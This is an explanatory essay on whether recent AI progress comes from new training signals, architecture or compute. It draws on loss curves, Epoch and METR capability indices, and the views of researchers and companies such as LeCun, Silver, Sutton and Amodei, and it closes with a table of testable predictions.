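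Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he thinks it misses much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored about 9 points higher on Epoch's index, although its later training may have improved as well. Yet o1 scored about 5 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, and o3 scored higher still. Kaplan notes that if a regulator or an industry agreement limited loss alone, GPT-4.5 would reach the limit before the more capable o3.

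Pachocki lists this weakness himself, accepting that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing loss. He and Kaplan mainly disagree about how to interpret this. Pachocki thinks o3 makes better use of abilities that its base model already had. That claim is testable only if someone specifies how much ability a base model with a loss of 0.90 contains. If the amount is fixed, gains from later training should eventually run out. OpenAI's models were still improving at nearly the same loss almost three years after GPT-4, which makes a low limit implausible but doesn't rule out a high one. Experiments with repeated attempts, like those of Yue and colleagues, provide more direct evidence on Pachocki's view than a loss curve can.

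Kaplan also considers a regulatory limit on loss easy to game. A laboratory could keep a model's loss above the limit and make the model more capable through reinforcement learning, even though the model itself has little opportunity to game next-word prediction during training.

### Why capability scores did not jump in 2026

If lower loss creates ability, we might expect capability scores to have accelerated in 2026 as well. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch's nor METR's capability index has a break in its trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR describes its index in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

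In a research note of December 5, METR researchers suggested that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains more from long reasoning can score higher even if its base model hardly improves. At OpenAI, longer reasoning may have produced most of the gains before 2026, and better pretraining more of them afterwards. Capability could then have kept rising at a similar rate while its main source changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis in unfinished work that has had less review than its usual reports.

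The scales themselves may also explain the absence of a jump. Points on a capability index don't measure equal amounts of ability, so a large improvement in open-ended mathematics might add little to a score based on tests that most strong models already pass. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper also describes the capabilities they track as getting harder to measure. For these reasons, the absence of a jump is weak evidence that better pretraining did little in 2026. But it does mean we can't convert a fall in loss into a given number of index points.

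### The acceleration of 2024

An earlier change in the capability trends fits the signal thesis better. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

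OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the April break in Epoch's index. A break date estimated from a small number of leading models could easily be off by a few months. The break can count as evidence for reasoning models only if the estimated date is too early, because a model can't affect public scores before its release.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful test. The researchers compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. They fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted later results, chiefly those of the next six months. They ran the test on Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning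 tasks.

Every measure except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models had an immediate advantage and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't establish that progress changed abruptly when reasoning models arrived. More reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater use of compute per answer also arrived within a few months of one another, so even if the change was abrupt, its timing can't show how much was due to verifiers and how much to longer answers.

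The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Its tasks give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI says recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on such work. The other three measures, which did accelerate, mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers automatically. If larger computers or better architectures had made models better at everything, WeirdML scores should probably have accelerated too. This pattern is stronger evidence than the dates alone that verifiers contributed to the acceleration.

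Epoch AI may have missed a real break in the WeirdML trend, because only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models. The limit of five attempts could also have held back models that normally benefit from trying many approaches. Evidence from other subjects where programs can't easily check answers would be more convincing, but few benchmarks in those subjects cover enough generations of models.

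The agreement between Epoch's index and METR's time horizon may also be weaker evidence than it seems. According to *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the 2024 acceleration in both may come from a shared measurement artefact. Researchers design benchmarks in response to what models can do, and laboratories train models for the kinds of task that benchmarks measure. If both measures lean towards tasks that laboratories had begun to train for, they don't provide independent evidence of a general acceleration. They could still be good evidence that the new training signal improved performance on the tasks for which laboratories used it.

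A new signal might also speed up progress only temporarily. In the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, one explanation for the faster growth in METR's time horizon is that compute for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) was rapidly catching up with compute for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget, the compute it uses can grow only as fast as the budget. On this account, the catch-up would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

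### Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025

METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes its conclusion that in October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

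METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its conclusion is better evidence than a public trend line because Anthropic gave METR internal data on compute, pretraining and reinforcement learning. If compute kept growing at its old rate, it may still have produced as much progress each year as before, while something else produced the additional progress. The finding also doesn't rule out a change in how Anthropic divided its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

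METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in research, with significant uncertainty. This doesn't settle whether training signals or architecture drove progress, because an AI assistant could help write verifiers, clean a corpus or redesign a network. Anthropic staff reported large benefits in interviews and surveys, but METR says such reports are hard to interpret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of its report, so outsiders can't check how METR ruled out other explanations.

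The estimated acceleration also depends on how one fits the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fitted a one-off jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The jump could reflect the benefits of a larger model, which would leave less acceleration to explain. The commenter lists hiring, a larger share of compute for reinforcement learning, and noise as other possible factors. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version of the index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on difficult mathematics. An acceleration on Anthropic's index might therefore be limited to the work that Anthropic's models do best.

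In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index reflected faster progress at OpenAI, whose models then held most of the top scores. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate in 2024, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had the year before. The writer suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have had the same effect at both companies but reached Anthropic later. Coding agents are a poor explanation for OpenAI's acceleration, because in 2024 they weren't good enough to help much with research.

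Two similar changes at different times are better evidence of a common cause than one change across the industry, because anything that affected both companies at once, such as better chips, should have affected both trends at about the same time. But the argument needs independent evidence that Anthropic greatly expanded its reinforcement learning shortly before its scores accelerated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, at least eight months before METR's break. Its release might have marked only the start of a gradual expansion, but using the acceleration to decide when that expansion became large enough would make the explanation circular.

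METR thinks that causes other than the use of AI in research probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. Data on how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic used for reinforcement learning each month would test the explanation much better than their release dates do.

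## What researchers argue and what companies pay for

People who build frontier models have seen many experiments that outsiders never will, including failures, so their opinions about what drives progress are useful evidence. But those opinions are weaker evidence than published experiments, because most of these people also have a product to sell, a company to fund or a career's work to defend. David Silver and Yann LeCun have each founded a company on the ideas they argue for, and Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, has to persuade investors to pay for chips. Their opinions are most useful when they concede a point to another camp, as several of them do.

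### The case for a new signal

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is by David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. They argue that laboratories have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. Human data also can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered. They conclude that further progress needs a new source of data that keeps improving as the model does. They propose experience, the data that an agent produces by acting and observing what happens.

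Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The premise that human data is nearly exhausted looks less secure than it did in 2025, because Patel and Han got gains from better web text and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell in 2026. However, model-written text may have contributed to OpenAI's improvement.

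Silver and Sutton also argue that human preferences limit a model. An expert who compares two cake recipes is guessing how the cakes will taste, so a model trained on the expert's choices can't discover a recipe that the expert undervalues. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward is based on the actual result. Silver and Sutton call such rewards grounded, and their examples include exam results, heart rate, profit and carbon dioxide levels.

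Grounded rewards can still be gamed. A tutoring system rewarded for exam results could drill students on likely questions and teach them little else. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine several grounded signals according to what the user wants, and adjusting it when the user is dissatisfied. That network would be a kind of reward model, so it could have the weaknesses that Gao and colleagues measured. Adjusting it would help, but Silver and Sutton accept that this offers no guarantee.

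They believe today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a good enough foundation, which suggests little need for a new architecture. But they also call for better methods of exploration, planning and estimating distant rewards, so they don't expect the new data to be enough without new algorithms.

Kevin Lu, who has worked at OpenAI, makes a historical version of the argument in a 2025 essay, *The Only Important Technology Is the Internet*. Lu thinks next-word prediction succeeded because the internet suited it, with a huge variety of text, from easy to difficult, that people kept adding to for their own reasons. Reinforcement learning still has no equivalent source, and Lu thinks researchers should look for one instead of refining architectures. But web text was already used on a large scale long before there was a transformer to take full advantage of it.

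### Yao on prior knowledge

Shunyu Yao, then at OpenAI, divides reinforcement learning into three parts in the 2025 essay *The Second Half*. The algorithm is how an agent learns, the environment is where it acts and gets rewards, and the priors are what it knows before it starts. For decades, researchers worked mostly on algorithms. OpenAI then concentrated on environments, trying to turn the internet and ordinary computer use into games agents could practise. Its agents mastered the video game Dota 2, but they never came close to using a computer well, and skills from one environment didn't carry over to another.

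Yao concludes that the missing part was prior knowledge, which language pretraining later supplied. But pretraining wasn't enough at first. In 2019, Yao trained an agent based on GPT-2 to play text adventure games. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and was no better at new ones. Yao thinks the solution was to let agents reason in words before acting.

It is odd that reasoning helps. Suppose one of two boxes contains $1 million, so a random choice is worth $500,000 on average. If you add infinitely many empty boxes, a random choice is worth nothing. Reasoning similarly gives an agent endless possible thoughts, most of them useless. Yao's intuitive explanation is that pretraining included many similar choices, so the model doesn't choose its thoughts at random.

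DeepSeek's results fit this account, since the base model's strength mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Yao's history only partly supports the signal thesis. The prior knowledge came from a training signal, next-word prediction, but environments with automatic rewards existed for years without producing a general agent.

Yao also gives architecture more credit than Lu does. Students in a Stanford course named the transformer, AlexNet and GPT-3 papers among the most influential in AI, and all three introduced models or training methods. *The Second Half* notes that the transformer paper had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on its main translation benchmark had about 1,300. But citations are a poor measure of what caused progress, because researchers cite the transformer paper whenever they use a transformer, and nobody wrote a paper introducing the web as a dataset for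 them to cite.

### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of relying on language models. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). As *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) explains, JEPA splits an input such as a picture or video into a visible part x and a hidden part y. One network, f, turns x into a list of numbers called a representation, and another, g, does the same for y. A third network, p, uses f(x) to predict g(y). In its simplest form, training minimises

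‖p(f(x)) − g(y)‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. A model that predicts pixels has to guess the position of every leaf on a windy day. JEPA can leave the leaves out of the representation and keep the fact that there is a tree.

This freedom also makes it easy for the system to minimize the loss without learning anything. If g gives every input the same representation, p can predict it perfectly and the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, they often make g slowly follow f instead of letting the optimizer adjust g directly. Next-word prediction avoids this problem because its target is fixed.

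Despite its name, JEPA is mainly a training objective. In *LeJEPA* (2025), LeCun and Randall Balestriero used one version of it to train both a vision transformer and a convolutional network on ImageNet pictures. A simple classifier identified 77.1% of pictures correctly using the transformer's representations and 78.5% using those of the convolutional network, which was twice as large. The method also beat an earlier form of JEPA on other image datasets, with a smaller model and less training.

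In 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more by watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). That is partly an argument for new data, so his case is closer to the signal thesis than it first appears. Morris guesses that the next breakthrough will come from one source of such data, video.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) criticise training more broadly. People choose the data, design the rewards and decide the order of the training stages, and the finished model learns essentially nothing from use. The researchers propose a system that learns both by observing and by acting, with a controller that decides when to do each. They call this an architecture, but it organises the learning process and doesn't specify a replacement for the transformer. They also cite Silver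 and Sutton's argument that models need to interact with their environment to go beyond human knowledge.

### What the new companies are betting on

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, distinguishes critics who blame the structure of language models from those who blame how the models are trained. The table applies this distinction to the companies it describes.

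| Company | What it wants to change | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, founded by LeCun | Objective and data: predict the consequences of actions from video and sensors | $1.03 billion, March 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence, founded by Silver | Signal: learn from experience without imitating people | Over $1 billion, April 2026 |
| World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li | Data and task: model physical spaces | $1 billion, early 2026 |
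| Odyssey | Data and task: generate interactive worlds | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Architecture: add symbolic reasoning to language models | $13.5 million, March 2026 |

Nearly all of this money went to companies that mainly want to change the training data or the objective. But the list is far from complete, and investors were also paying for famous founders. The label "world model" is also not very informative. In March 2026, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would be using it to raise money.

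World models also need a lot of data. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compares current ones to GPT-2. To improve them, start-ups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry, so this alternative to language models may depend on scaling up data too.

Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs comes closest to blaming the architecture alone. Cao compares a language model to a net that becomes denser with more data and parameters but always has holes, and argues that such a model can't invent truly new concepts by itself. Unreasonable Labs says its system designed a strong, flexible, lightweight material modelled on a butterfly's wing. But when the writer and editor at the publication Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, they thought its designs looked similar. OpenAI's results on open mathematics problems also count against Cao's view, unless new theorems don't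 require new concepts.

Experiments on what transformers learn about the world have had mixed results. Researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal picture of the board without ever being shown one. Others trained transformers that predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the models' internal maps contained impossible streets. Since both experiments used transformers to predict sequences, the architecture alone can't explain the errors in the New York maps.

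The large laboratories haven't ruled out a new architecture. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to look for one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) still needs one or two big ideas.

### Amodei's list

In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever new methods matter little and that only about seven things matter much: raw compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, how long training lasts, an objective that can keep scaling, and two ways of keeping the numbers inside the network stable. His examples of scalable objectives were next-word prediction and reinforcement learning towards a goal.

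Only the items on stability concern the network's design. This resembles the conclusion of Smith and colleagues that compute and data matter most once a design is sensible. Three of the seven items concern data or the objective, so even this well-known statement of the compute view includes much of the signal thesis. But the items aren't weighted by importance, so the list is compatible with a leap caused by larger computers, better data or verifiers. Only a leap that depended on an unusual new architecture would clearly contradict it.

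Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, sees compute's role as more temporary. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks AI has now returned to research "just with big computers". OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, by contrast, still credits large-scale pretraining with creating the abilities that later training stages bring out.

### What companies pay for

AI laboratories pay specialist companies for worked examples, expert judgements and training environments. According to Epoch AI, revenue at one supplier, Surge AI, had passed $1 billion by August 2025, and its rival Scale AI was probably about as large. OpenAI and Anthropic were each spending billions on data, including reinforcement-learning environments. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following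 year.

The kind of data that laboratories buy is also changing. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a Scale AI manager said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale sells this work, so it benefits if demand appears high. The manager also said that models trained this way generalise to some extent but have fundamental limitations, a more convincing claim because it doesn't help Scale's sales.

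Compute costs more than data. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and training. SemiAnalysis expects spending on reinforcement learning, much of it for compute, to exceed the billions that companies already spend on pretraining.

These sums don't measure how much each input contributed to progress. Google published the transformer, so other companies could use it for free. It barely appears in their budgets, even if it saved them as much compute as Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Training with a verifier can also be cheap, as it was for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

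Even if a company divides its budget perfectly, its spending shows only how much a little more of each input would help. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 10 points to a model's score and each doubling of data adds 2. The best plan is to spend five times as much on compute as on data. If data becomes 64 times cheaper the next year, the company can buy 64 times as much for the same money, which is six doublings and adds 12 points. Data would account for all of that year's progress, even though compute still took five-sixths of the budget.

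A laboratory may spend more on environments because they work well, or because each one teaches a narrow skill and the laboratory needs thousands of them. Either way, the purchases show that people with access to internal results expect new environments to be worth the price.

### Predictions to check

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the laboratories' current bet that a model that learns to complete millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments will become a general problem solver, but predicts that the next advance will come from models that learn while they work.

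LeCun doubts that larger language models will reach human-level intelligence. At a conference in June 2026, he said there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). Amodei, who coined the phrase, said in the February interview that there was a 90% chance of such a system within ten years and about an even chance within one to three.

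| Source | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | Agents' own experience will overtake human data in scale and quality | Leading models in the early 2030s still improve mainly by learning from human text |
| Lu | Reinforcement learning needs a data source as rich as the internet | Hand-built environments produce a broadly capable agent |
| *The Second Half* | A general training recipe will keep beating specialised methods, and evaluation will matter more than training | Specialised methods regularly beat the next general model |
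| LeCun | No "country of geniuses" in 2027, and today's kind of language model loses its central role by about 2030 | Such a system appears in 2027, or language models still dominate after 2030 |
| Amodei | A "country of geniuses" by 2036, probably without a fundamentally new method | No such system by then, or one that depends on a new architecture |
| *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* | The next breakthrough will be learning during use | A comparable leap from models that stop learning once released |

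Only LeCun and Amodei gave dates, so the early 2030s in the first row is a suggested deadline. Some outcomes would not settle the argument about causes. If the next major advance came from a model trained on video with JEPA, Morris could credit the video, LeCun the objective and Amodei the compute. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train a conventional model on the same video with the same compute, and train a JEPA model on text.
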